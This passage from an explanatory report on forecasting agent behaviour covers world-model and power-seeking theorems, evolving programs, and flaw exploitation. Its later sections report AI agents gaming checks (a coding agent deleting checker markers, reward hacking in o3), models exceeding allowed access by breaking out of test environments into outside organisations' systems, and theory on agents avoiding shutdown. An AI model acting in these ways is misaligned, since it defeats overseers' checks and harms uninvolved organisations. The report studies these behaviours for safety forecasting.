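| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no useful bound. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice. Going beyond depth 50 helped little, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents themselves had learned.

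The team built the agents in these experiments with an explicit model. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The recovery procedure used only the agent's choices, so the experiments fairly test whether it can find a model that exists. But because the model was built in, they don't show that success makes an agent develop one. A test of that forecast would use agents trained without an explicit model.

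### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

Many trained policies are random to some degree, and most realistic environments are only partly visible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, with some tradeoffs.

For random policies, the proof works only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets succeeds exactly half the time. Even the better bet can't succeed more than all the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is never above one half, yet its choices can't be used to infer anything about the hatch. When the failure rate is below one half, the bound is still looser than for a deterministic agent. At depth 101, with a failure rate of 0.2 and a transition that happens half the time, the maximum error is about 0.13, compared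 with 0.08 for a deterministic agent.

Surprisingly, the extension to partial observability holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. The agent needs knowledge only for its first choice. After that move, it can wander at random and will eventually pull the lever as often as it needs to, without ever knowing where it is.

The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same can achieve them all perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes also warns that the result might not hold if the agent is penalized for taking too long. Real tasks usually have time limits, so the extension covers less than its title suggests.

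Another of Cifuentes's results strengthens the original theorem. For deterministic agents in fully visible environments, goals with two alternatives are enough, such as "the hatch opens three times in a row or stays shut five times in a row". The error also shrinks faster with depth, roughly as (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. This partly answers the worry about odd goals, since runs of successes are closer than exact counts to what designers want from an agent.

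### A conditional forecast

The forecast is that an agent that succeeds widely enough has predictive knowledge of its environment. As with the argument that AdA would explore, most of the uncertainty is about whether training will produce such an agent. The theorem doesn't give a probability or a date for that. But a forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of it should also think there is at least a 30% chance that training will produce an agent with a world model. The figure could be higher, because an agent might learn an accurate model and still fail at its goals through bad planning.

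We also can't infer from the theorem what the agent will do with its knowledge, since two agents with the same model could pursue opposite goals. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because small failures accumulate over long goals. Suppose each extra sub-goal reduces an agent's chance of success, relative to the best policy, by 1%. For a transition that happens half the time, the bound on the model's error falls from 0.25 at depth 10 to 0.12 at depth 100, then rises to 0.39 at depth 500. The bound therefore never implies that such an agent has a very accurate model, however long its goals become.

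In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a suboptimal deterministic agent acts only on the current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it fails more often. They argue that we should expect agents to have accurate models only of the parts of the world they handle well, and they offer a way to certify individual transitions. For transitions that pass, their bound on the error at depth 100 is 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the original theorem.

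They also tried this in a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they put these at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. Certification requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to compare with the agent's choices. It is therefore more useful for auditing an agent in a world the auditor already understands than for forecasting what an agent will know about an unfamiliar one.

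The agents in the earlier cases fall well outside the theorem's assumptions. XLand's agents saw only part of their world, and they failed when they had to build several ramps in a row. The theorem requires success on deep tasks, which success on many different tasks does not guarantee.

### Keeping options open

An older theorem leads to a forecast about behaviour rather than knowledge. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) found in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown.

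Suppose an agent at a junction can go left to a single room or right to a choice of three, and then stays forever in the room it enters. The rooms are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points per step in some order. To maximize its long-run average, the agent should go to the room worth 4. There are 24 ways to assign the values, and in 18 of them the best room is on the right. If the room on the left stands for being shut down, avoiding shutdown is optimal in 75% of the assignments.

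The general proof starts with any reward function that makes going left optimal. Swapping the value of the left-hand room with that of a room on the right makes going right optimal, so every reward function that favours the left has at least one counterpart that favours the right. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man and conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid dying immediately, even though most of the reward functions they count look nothing like the game's score.

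They define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions. If the rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state where the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3.

### Whether training draws goals at random

We can predict what most agents will do by counting reward functions only if training is about equally likely to produce any of them. It isn't, because designers choose rewards for a purpose and training then shapes what the agent learns. In the junction example, a designer who wants the agent to go left can put the 4 on the left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

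Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reply by counting only the goals consistent with training. They assume that the agent learns a reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Training does not determine this function's rewards for states the agent never visited, so the swapping argument still applies to those states. If the agent enters a new situation where it can either shut down or reach any of n states that it can keep revisiting, at least n/(n + 1) of the remaining goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% when n is nine.

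This is an improvement because it allows training to rule goals out. But Krakovna and Kramar still assume that training picks at random from the remaining goals, and they say this assumption needs further study. Their own example casts doubt on it. In the game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, but one closely related to what it had done in training. Assigning values to unfamiliar states at random would seldom produce anything so orderly. The proof also assumes that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training, which is a more drastic change than most agents will face.

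Two other replies address different parts of the objection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorem from optimal agents to more realistic ones. It requires only that changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices in the right way, which is true of many kinds of decision-making. The result doesn't establish which goals these agents will have. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would favour dangerous goals, rather than assuming that goals are drawn at random. An agent with such goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high reward it earned would reinforce its goals. Experiments would have to settle whether training works this way.

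Even a correct count of goals may not predict behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems don't establish the much stronger claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. This is a good objection to using the theorems as proof of catastrophe, but a weaker objection to the modest forecast that agents will often avoid shutdown when nothing in their goals counts against it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that the claim is more likely to predict behaviour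 if agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

The world-model theorem is a better basis for a forecast because its condition concerns success, which researchers can at least partly measure. The option-keeping theorem needs a probability for each goal that training might produce, and nobody knows how to calculate one. Researchers could still test the random-draw assumption by training a hundred agents with different seeds, putting each in an unfamiliar situation with a shutdown action and nine other states where it could stay, and counting how many avoid shutdown. If far fewer than 90 did, at least one of Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions would be wrong for that kind of training.

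## Repeated runs of evolving programs: what recurs and what varies

Counting how often a competence appears across a hundred trained agents would take a lot of compute in a game like hide-and-seek. It takes much less with short programs that evolve inside a simulated computer. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) ran such a system 96 times, each time from a different starting program. Over time, programs from separate runs became more alike in how they fared against opponents, but their code stayed as varied as before.

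### Programs that fight over a computer

The programs compete in Core War, a game from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, and a simulator loads them at random places in a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The warriors take turns executing instructions, and the last one running wins. A warrior can split into several processes, and it survives as long as one of them does. Because code and data share the same memory, a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code, for instance with an instruction that terminates any process that executes it. Some warriors scatter these "bombs" across the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for the opponent's code before attacking it.

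In *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use the name for species that must keep adapting because their rivals do. Kumar and colleagues start with one human-written warrior, w<sub>0</sub>, and evolve a second to beat it, then a third to beat both, and so on. The winner of round t is

$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Fitness}(w;\{w_0,\dots,w_{t-1}\})\big].$$

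At each step of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points, so a warrior gains both by staying alive and by eliminating others. In a duel, the warriors earn one point each if both survive to the end, but a warrior that eliminates its rival halfway through earns 1.5.

In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini writes new warriors and modifies old ones. An archive sorts the warriors by how many threads they start and how much memory they reach, and keeps the best of each type. This gives weak but unusual warriors a chance to lead to something better. Replacing the archive with a single slot lowered performance.

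### Similar behaviour from different code

Evolving a warrior against a single fixed opponent produces a specialist. The team evolved specialists against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, they beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. The repeated rounds were meant to produce more robust warriors, and the team tracked robustness with three measures.

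| Measure | What it records | Change over the rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generality | The share of 317 human-written warriors that the evolved warrior beats or ties | Rises |
| Behaviour | The list of its scores against each of the 317 | Varies less between runs |
| Code | A list of numbers, computed by a text-embedding model, that represents the source code | Varies as much as before |

The rise in generality is unsurprising, since programs that can cope with many threats do better as the list of opponents grows. The team describes the convergence between runs, also a broad result, as "largely unexpected". In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the designers had foreseen the broad result but missed some of the strategies.

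The convergence is also weak. It does not appear in every run, only in statistics over many runs. It fits a logarithmic curve, so the variation falls by about the same amount each time the number of rounds doubles. Achieving twice the reduction seen after 16 rounds would take 256 rounds in total. A forecast that the next run's warrior will behave like the last one's would therefore be much too strong.

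Some of the convergence might be a side effect of rising generality, because two warriors that beat every opponent will have similar scores however differently they fight. To simplify, suppose each run's warrior has the same probability p of beating a given opponent. The variance between runs is then p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9. But warriors that began at 28% would have to pass 72% before the variance fell below its starting level. Comparing only warriors of equal generality would show how much convergence remains.

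All the runs also used the same language model to propose changes, the same instructions, and the same kind of archive to select what to keep. Repeating the experiment with a different model would show whether this behaviour recurs because of the game or because GPT-4.1 mini keeps proposing similar changes. The finding about code has a separate weakness, because the source text can include comments written by the language model, so two programs that work in the same way could have different text embeddings.

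The number of earlier winners each new warrior faced affected whether the rounds made progress. When new warriors faced only the previous winner, the runs contained many rock-paper-scissors cycles. Making them face as many as ten earlier winners reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

### Judging a program without running it

Measuring a warrior's generality takes 317 match-ups of up to 80,000 steps, and a small change in the code can reverse the result. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple linear model to estimate generality from an embedding of the source code alone. The model explained 46.1% of the variance among warriors it had not trained on. Its typical error was about 27% smaller than that of always guessing the average (√(1 − 0.461) ≈ 0.73).

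The model's predictions are accurate enough to discard unpromising programs before testing them, but not to replace the battles. The score may also overstate their accuracy. If close relatives from the same run were in both the training and test data, the model could do well by recognising families of programs. The instruction that starts a new thread might be a real cue, because warriors with many threads tended to do best and an opponent has to stop every thread to win.

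As with the coarse-grained automata of Israeli and Goldenfeld, a broad property is partly predictable here without simulating every step. But the model applies only to programs that already exist, so it can't be used to predict, before a run begins, what kind of program will evolve.

### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, an older system that offers a clearer example of a broad result that recurs. Programs in Tierra have no opponents to beat and only have to copy themselves. Ray put a single program of 80 instructions into a memory with room for 60,000. Copying errors produced variants, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

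Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. A parasite lacks the code for copying, so it executes a neighbour's copying code instead. Immune hosts evolved later, as did parasites that got around the immunity and "hyper-parasites", which take over a parasite's processor and use it to copy themselves. Ray had written the ancestor to help debug the simulator and had given it no ability except self-replication.

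Someone who knew Tierra's rules could have predicted that parasites would appear, and roughly when. Tierra prevents programs from overwriting one another but lets them read and execute one another's code. Changing one particular bit makes the ancestor calculate its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacks the copying code and has to use another program's. Copying the ancestor's 80 instructions (400 bits) flips 0.03 to 0.08 bits on average, so this exact error should occur about once in 5,000 to 12,500 copies. Each copy takes about 813 executed instructions, so the first parasite of this type should appear after about 4 to 10 million. Other errors can also produce parasites, so the first parasite of any type should appear somewhat sooner. The calculation is easy only in hindsight, because a forecaster would first have to think of parasitism.

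Other features varied more. In one run, programs evolved a new way to measure their length, by finding their midpoint and doubling the distance to it. In several long runs that favoured neither small nor large programs, the dominant programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time, then abruptly gave way to programs of about 400 to 800. This change came after anywhere from 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, so a forecaster who correctly predicted it could still have misjudged its timing by a factor of about eight.

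### Chance and history

Ray's observations come from runs with various settings. To isolate the effect of chance, Taylor and Hallam (1998), in *Replaying the Tape*, ran a similar system, Cosmos, 19 times and changed only the random seed. They compared every pair of runs on measures such as program length, copying time and diversity. They estimated that each run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others.

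They then compared how much each measure changed from one sample to the next, and almost all the significant differences disappeared. They concluded that the runs behaved in the same general way but that small differences accumulated. Similarly, two people who toss a coin to decide whether each step goes left or right can end up far apart even though they follow the same rule. This explanation is plausible, but the second test had only nine changes per run to work with, so it could easily have missed real differences.

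Taylor and Hallam also worked out how many runs an experiment needs. If each rerun has at most a two-thirds chance of matching the original, the chance that n reruns all match it is at most (2/3)<sup>n</sup>. This falls below 5% at eight reruns, so they recommend nine runs in total. With three runs, as in hide-and-seek, all three would match up to 44% of the time at the same odds.

*Replaying Life's Virtual Tape* (Bundy, 2021) lists adaptation, chance and history as three influences on evolving programs. To study them, Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, moved copies of evolved populations into new environments. The populations adapted quickly, but their past still affected their fitness. History mattered less when the new environment was very different from the old one, which suggests that knowing a population's past matters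 most to a forecaster when its environment changes only a little.

Biologists have asked the same question about life. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted that anything like humans would evolve again if "life's tape" were replayed. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, reviewed many small replays of evolution, mostly with microbes. They found that populations from the same ancestor often improved by similar amounts in the same environment, but differed more in their traits and more still in their genes. Populations that were similarly fit in the environment where they had evolved often differed more in fitness in other environments. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, likewise finds unpredictable mutations but some predictability at higher levels.

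Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, evolved the same way of feeding with different anatomy. Both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out, but the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye uses a finger. A prediction that some animal would evolve to eat the grubs would have been right in both cases, but it would not have specified what the animal would look like.

Some broad abilities rarely recur. In an experiment with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, only one evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen in more than 65,000 generations. If each population had a one-in-twelve chance, a researcher with three populations would have missed the ability 77% of the time. One success in 12 is compatible with true rates from about 0.2% to 38%.

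Blount and colleagues conclude that populations with very different histories are less likely to converge. *Digital Red Queen* seems to conflict with this, since its 96 runs converged despite starting from different human-written programs. Biologists suspect that closely related populations converge because they share genes and ways of developing. The language model may have had a similar effect by giving unrelated warriors a common source of new code.

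### Splitting a run into copies

A forecaster can't learn from any of these comparisons at what point in a run the outcome is settled. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a forking experiment that could show this, because the copies of a run share one history up to the split and differ only in their random seeds afterwards.

If all the copies end up alike, there are two possible reasons. The outcome may have been settled before the split, or every run may end that way whatever happens. Researchers can distinguish these by splitting several independent runs. If Y is the outcome and H<sub>t</sub> is everything that happened up to the split at time t, then

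$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid H_t]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid H_t)\big].$$

The first term is the variation that history has already fixed, and the second is the variation still to come. Suppose a competence appears in half of all runs, and that by the time of the split, half of the runs have become more likely to develop it and the others less likely:

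| Time of split | Chance in the favoured runs | Chance in the others | Variation already fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Early | 70% | 30% | 16% |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 64% |
| At the end | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Monitoring a run's early stages, even in detail, would give useful warning only if most of the variation between runs was fixed during those stages.

Researchers in biology and artificial life have run closely related experiments. Further replays of the *E. coli* experiment showed that growth on citrate depended on particular mutations that had occurred by chance long before the ability appeared. Wagenaar and Adami continued evolution from copies of evolved populations, but changed the environment at the same time. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues wrote that researchers doing such work had not studied safety or used recent open-ended algorithms.

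Neither hide-and-seek nor *Digital Red Queen* fills this gap, because their runs were separate from the start. Kumar and colleagues' system would suit the experiment well. Researchers could save the list of winners after ten rounds, continue from it 20 times, each with a new seed, and measure how much the runs diverge in behaviour and code. This would also separate the effects of the starting warrior and chance, which the 96 runs mix together.

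### Seeds in recent self-play

Several 2026 studies of self-play compare separately trained agents, and their results depend on how much freedom the task allows. In one game from *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. As with the ten levers, a forecaster could predict that the agents will agree on a landmark but not which one. If every run picked a landmark at random, four runs would cover 4 × (1 − 0.75<sup>4</sup>) ≈ 2.7 landmarks on average, and all four about 9% of the time. Teiletche and colleagues also trained agents to work with partners taken from separate self-play runs. In all five repeats, the trained agent earned nothing with at least one unfamiliar partner, perhaps because its training partners had not covered every landmark.

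Strategies that earn the same reward aren't always equally likely to emerge. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a matching game with four equally rewarded conventions, which contain one, one, two and six actions. Self-play found the larger conventions far more often. If any two actions from the same convention count as a match, untrained agents that choose at random will have 1 + 1 + 4 + 36 = 42 ways to succeed, and 36 of them belong to the largest convention. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the most common outcome before the first run by working out which convention agents were most likely to match on by chance.

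In the card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from their partner. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, calculated how often each play would fail if the player took the hints literally, then subtracted the actual failure rate. Their most advanced agents often play a card immediately after learning its colour. If they took the hints literally, these plays would fail 41.1% of the time, but they fail only 0.8% of the time. The difference of 40.3 percentage points suggests that a colour hint has come to mean "play this card".

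Agents from five training seeds agreed closely about common situations, where the variation between seeds, beyond sampling noise, was only 3% to 9% of the difference itself. The large disagreements were all in rare situations, each of which accounted for at most 0.87% of plays. In one, the difference ranged from 13.9 to 44.8 points depending on the seed. The runs probably diverge in rare situations because agents get little practice in them and lose little by handling them unusually.

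The training method may partly explain the agreement. These agents were trained with off-belief learning, which starts from an agent that reads hints literally, then adds conventions level by level. Ordinary self-play leaves Hanabi agents much freer to invent private codes.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested agents from five seeds in all 25 pairings and found that they drove about as well with one another as with copies of themselves. Roads and lanes may leave drivers fewer equally good conventions to choose from.

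### The next run and the first

Recurrence is direct evidence about the next run of the same system. A simple way to turn it into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. If a competence has appeared in s of n runs, and every underlying success rate seemed equally likely at the outset, the probability that it appears in the next run is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

| Runs so far | Runs with the competence | Forecast for the next run |
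| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 80% |
| 9 | 9 | 91% |
| 12 | 1 | 14% |

The 50% in the first row is only the starting assumption, and it would be the same for any competence, however far-fetched. The rule also can't be applied until someone has named the competence. Before the first run of Tierra, a forecaster had no data on how often parasites appear, and might not have thought to ask about them.

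Without earlier runs to draw on, a forecast for a system's first run might be based on the system's rules, as with Tierra's unprotected code or the sizes of the conventions in the matching game, or on the record of similar systems. Using that record requires judging which systems are similar enough, and repeating one of them more often doesn't make that judgement more reliable.

Earlier runs can be a less reliable guide to the next one if its design changes or it runs for longer. Suppose a forecaster had watched a hundred of Ray's size-neutral runs and stopped each at 150 million instructions. All of them would presumably have contained only small programs, and Laplace's rule would have given a 99% chance that the next run would too. That forecast would have been good for another run of the same length but poor for a long one, because large programs eventually took over in every long run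 that Ray describes.

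## Exploiting flaws in simulators and reward functions

If an environment contains an error that agents can turn into reward, agents that train there for long enough will probably end up using it, because a longer run gives every rare event more chances to happen. Such flaw exploitation can involve an error in the simulator, the reward function or the test. A forecaster can predict it without a theory of what the agents know, provided that some flaw earns reward and training reinforces whatever earns reward.

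### How rare accidents become habits

An agent that acts partly at random will occasionally stumble on a flaw. If p is the probability that this happens in one episode, the probability that it happens at least once in N episodes is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If p is one in 100 million, the chance of a discovery is 22% after 25 million episodes, roughly when the hide-and-seek agents learned to build forts. It is 98% after 380 million, by which time the seekers were box surfing. A designer who saw nothing odd in the first 25 million episodes would therefore have learned little about the later ones.

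The formula assumes that the flaw exists, that p never changes, that episodes are independent and that one discovery is enough. Real training breaks most of these assumptions. Seekers that had not yet learned to climb ramps must have been far less likely to surf than seekers that had, so p can rise as agents learn other things. A single discovery can also be outweighed by the other episodes in its batch. If only one discovery in ten changed the policy permanently, the chance of such a change within 380 million episodes would be 32%.

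Nobody knows p in advance, which is a bigger difficulty. If p were one in 10 billion, the chance after 380 million episodes would be under 4%. A forecaster who considered the two values equally likely should say about 51%, which is not very informative.

The general forecast becomes much stronger if the simulator has many flaws. If there are ten, each with a one-in-100-million chance of being found per episode, agents have a 92% chance of finding at least one within 25 million episodes. A guess about which flaw agents would find first would still be right at most one time in ten. Fixing one of the ten flaws only lowers the chance of a discovery to 89%.

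### Anecdotes from digital evolution

Researchers in digital evolution breed programs or simulated creatures by copying them, varying the copies and keeping the ones that score best. For decades they told one another stories about results that had gone wrong in clever ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these stories from more than 50 researchers.

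The stories include flaws in scoring rules, simulators and tests. In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground, hoping they would evolve legs or snake-like movement. Instead they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which gave them a high average speed over ten seconds. When Sims evolved swimmers, some twitched small body parts so quickly that errors built up in the simulator's approximate calculation of their motion and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. GenProg, a system that evolved repairs for faulty programs, compared each program's output with target files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and all the other programs.

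Several researchers fixed one flaw and then found another. Peter Krcah rewarded creatures for the height of their centre of gravity and sometimes got tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how far the lowest block rose from the ground, and got creatures that kicked off and somersaulted without jumping. William Punch worked with physicists to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their model, the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Repeated failures like these would be expected if there were many flaws to begin with. But repairs worked for Sims, whose creatures eventually evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

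Some exploits recurred reliably. In the video game NERO, robots "consistently evolved" a wiggle that let them walk up walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine. After seeing it once, the developers could have forecast it for the next run. They could have forecast it earlier only if they had known about the bug, in which case they would presumably have fixed it.

Exploiting flaws differs from the other competences because designers normally remove a flaw once they foresee how agents could exploit it. They can leave a box in place even if they foresee how agents might use it. The remaining flaws are mostly ones that nobody has thought of, so forecasts of specific exploits will tend to fail even where exploits recur in every run.

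Most of these systems had a fixed goal, so the stories are evidence about optimisation in general rather than about open-ended training. Training on changing tasks could make exploits rarer, because a trick that works in one world may fail in the next, or more common, because agents try out more of the simulator.

### Faulty rewards and more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. To see which flaws agents would exploit, they trained agents on each faulty reward and then scored them on the true reward, meaning the one a designer would have wanted. They mainly varied the size of the agents' networks.

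In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size. In one task, cars had to merge onto a highway. The true reward depended on commute times, but the faulty one used average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slightly slowing the traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars before the merge and left them there. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, so the average speed went up even though the average commute got longer.

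The type of fault seems to have mattered:

| Type of fault | Example | Cases in which the true reward fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong quantity | Speed instead of commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Too narrow a measurement | Speed near the merge only | 1 of 1 |

These numbers are too small to rely on, but they suggest that a forecaster could do better by reading the reward function than by applying a single rate to all flaws. The overall rate is also uncertain, because five in nine is compatible with true rates from about 21% to 86%, and these nine faults aren't a random sample of the mistakes designers make. The other four faults weren't all safe, since one of them, in Riverraid, lowered the true reward when training ran longer.

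The abrupt drops make it hard to forecast from a trend. A designer who tested small networks on the merging task would have seen them drive sensibly and could not have predicted the parked cars from the scores.

Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote every flaw in their reward functions, but their agents also exploited a simulator bug that the team didn't know about. One of their Riverraid rewards encouraged the agent to stay alive while shooting as little as possible. More capable agents mostly flew better under this reward and also earned more true reward, so the flaw looked harmless. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the simulation keeps running, so the plane stays alive with no need to shoot.

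### Coding agents and language models

The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) is closer to open-ended training. It is a language-model coding agent that produces new versions of itself by modifying its own code. An archive keeps earlier versions, any of which can become the parent of a new branch. The designers did not let the agent change the archive or the way parents are chosen, so it could not rewrite the rules that decide which versions survive.

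The agent could still interfere with a test. Language models often claim to have used a tool when they haven't, and the researchers asked the agent to correct this. A checking function used special markers in the agent's log to detect false claims. One version of the agent removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and got a perfect score because the checker had nothing left to detect. Someone who noticed that the agent could edit code its own test depended on might well have predicted this. But one case doesn't show how often such interference happens.

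Researchers have measured how often ordinary language models exploit faults in the reward or the scoring, which is usually called reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers exploited bugs in its scoring code or tampered with the task. OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, but in less than 1% of runs on another, larger set. METR attributes the difference to the model being able to see the whole scoring function on the research tasks.

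These rates are far higher than one in 100 million. At 30%, ten runs give a 97% chance of seeing at least one hack. An agent that starts from random weights has to find a flaw by chance, whereas a language model has already learned from text about code, tests and ways to cheat them. METR also found that the models could tell that users would not want this behaviour, and disavowed it when asked. The formula still applies, but the number of episodes is no longer the main obstacle, so the forecaster has to consider what the model can observe and what it has already learned.

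In 2025, researchers at Anthropic deliberately raised the rate of reward hacking by teaching a model ways to cheat and then training it on real coding tasks where cheating was rewarded. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users, which they did not expect. According to Particle News, telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by roughly 75–90%, even when it kept hacking at rates above 99%. These hacking rates don't indicate how often models would cheat in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and gave it tasks where it could. But the experiment does show that forecasters can correctly predict that a model will exploit flaws and still miss the most harmful consequences.

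### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (2026), a post on the blog Notes by Lex, describes the break-in as a way to get the solutions to the test. If that is right, this was reward hacking that harmed others outside OpenAI.

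Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the environment to reach the internet.

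Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At this rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of at least one such run in 10,000 and a 99% chance in 100,000. But the runs were not independent, because four of the six involved the same exercise and the same organisation. Counting those four as one event reduces the 35% to 19%.

Other tests produced far higher rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and reported the results in its September 2026 assessment of its own incidents.

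| Situation | Model | Share of runs with serious out-of-scope actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past cybersecurity tests | Several Claude models | 0.004% |
| AISI exercise with internet access | Mythos 5 | 21% |
| Simulated exercise with no permitted solution | Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| The same simulated exercise | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |

The rows don't count exactly the same actions, but that can't explain a range this wide. Most of the past tests probably gave the model little reason to look outside, whereas in the simulated exercise it could only succeed by doing so. A forecast that "the model will exploit a flaw in its test" should therefore include how often the model will meet a flaw and whether it will have another way to succeed.

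These runs were also tests rather than training, so they show what the models did when they encountered a flaw, but not whether training would have reinforced that behavior. The incidents don't show that open-ended training was responsible either, because that would depend on how the companies chose the models' training tasks.

### What the developers foresaw

Before anyone found the incidents, Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5, the document that describes the model's tests, that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". A reader could reasonably have forecast that the model would go too far in pursuing its task on some run.

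Readers of the card had no reason to expect the harm that followed. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were more severe cases of behaviour it had already described, not a new kind of misalignment, and that its tests before release had not shown the behaviour could be this severe. Those tests had never included the kind of situation that brought it out, a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

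In 2022, years before the cases above, Pan and colleagues made a broader prediction that reward hacking would become more pronounced as developers used more resources, unless somebody took countermeasures. The reports of 2025 fit this forecast, but its condition makes it hard to refute, because any decrease in hacking can be attributed to countermeasures. A fair test has to compare the same model with and without a given countermeasure.

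### Training and repairs

Anthropic has since run such comparisons. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks inside sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. They had deliberately weakened the sandboxes and placed something useful outside. A Chinese news report, 杨's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (2026), lists 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios.

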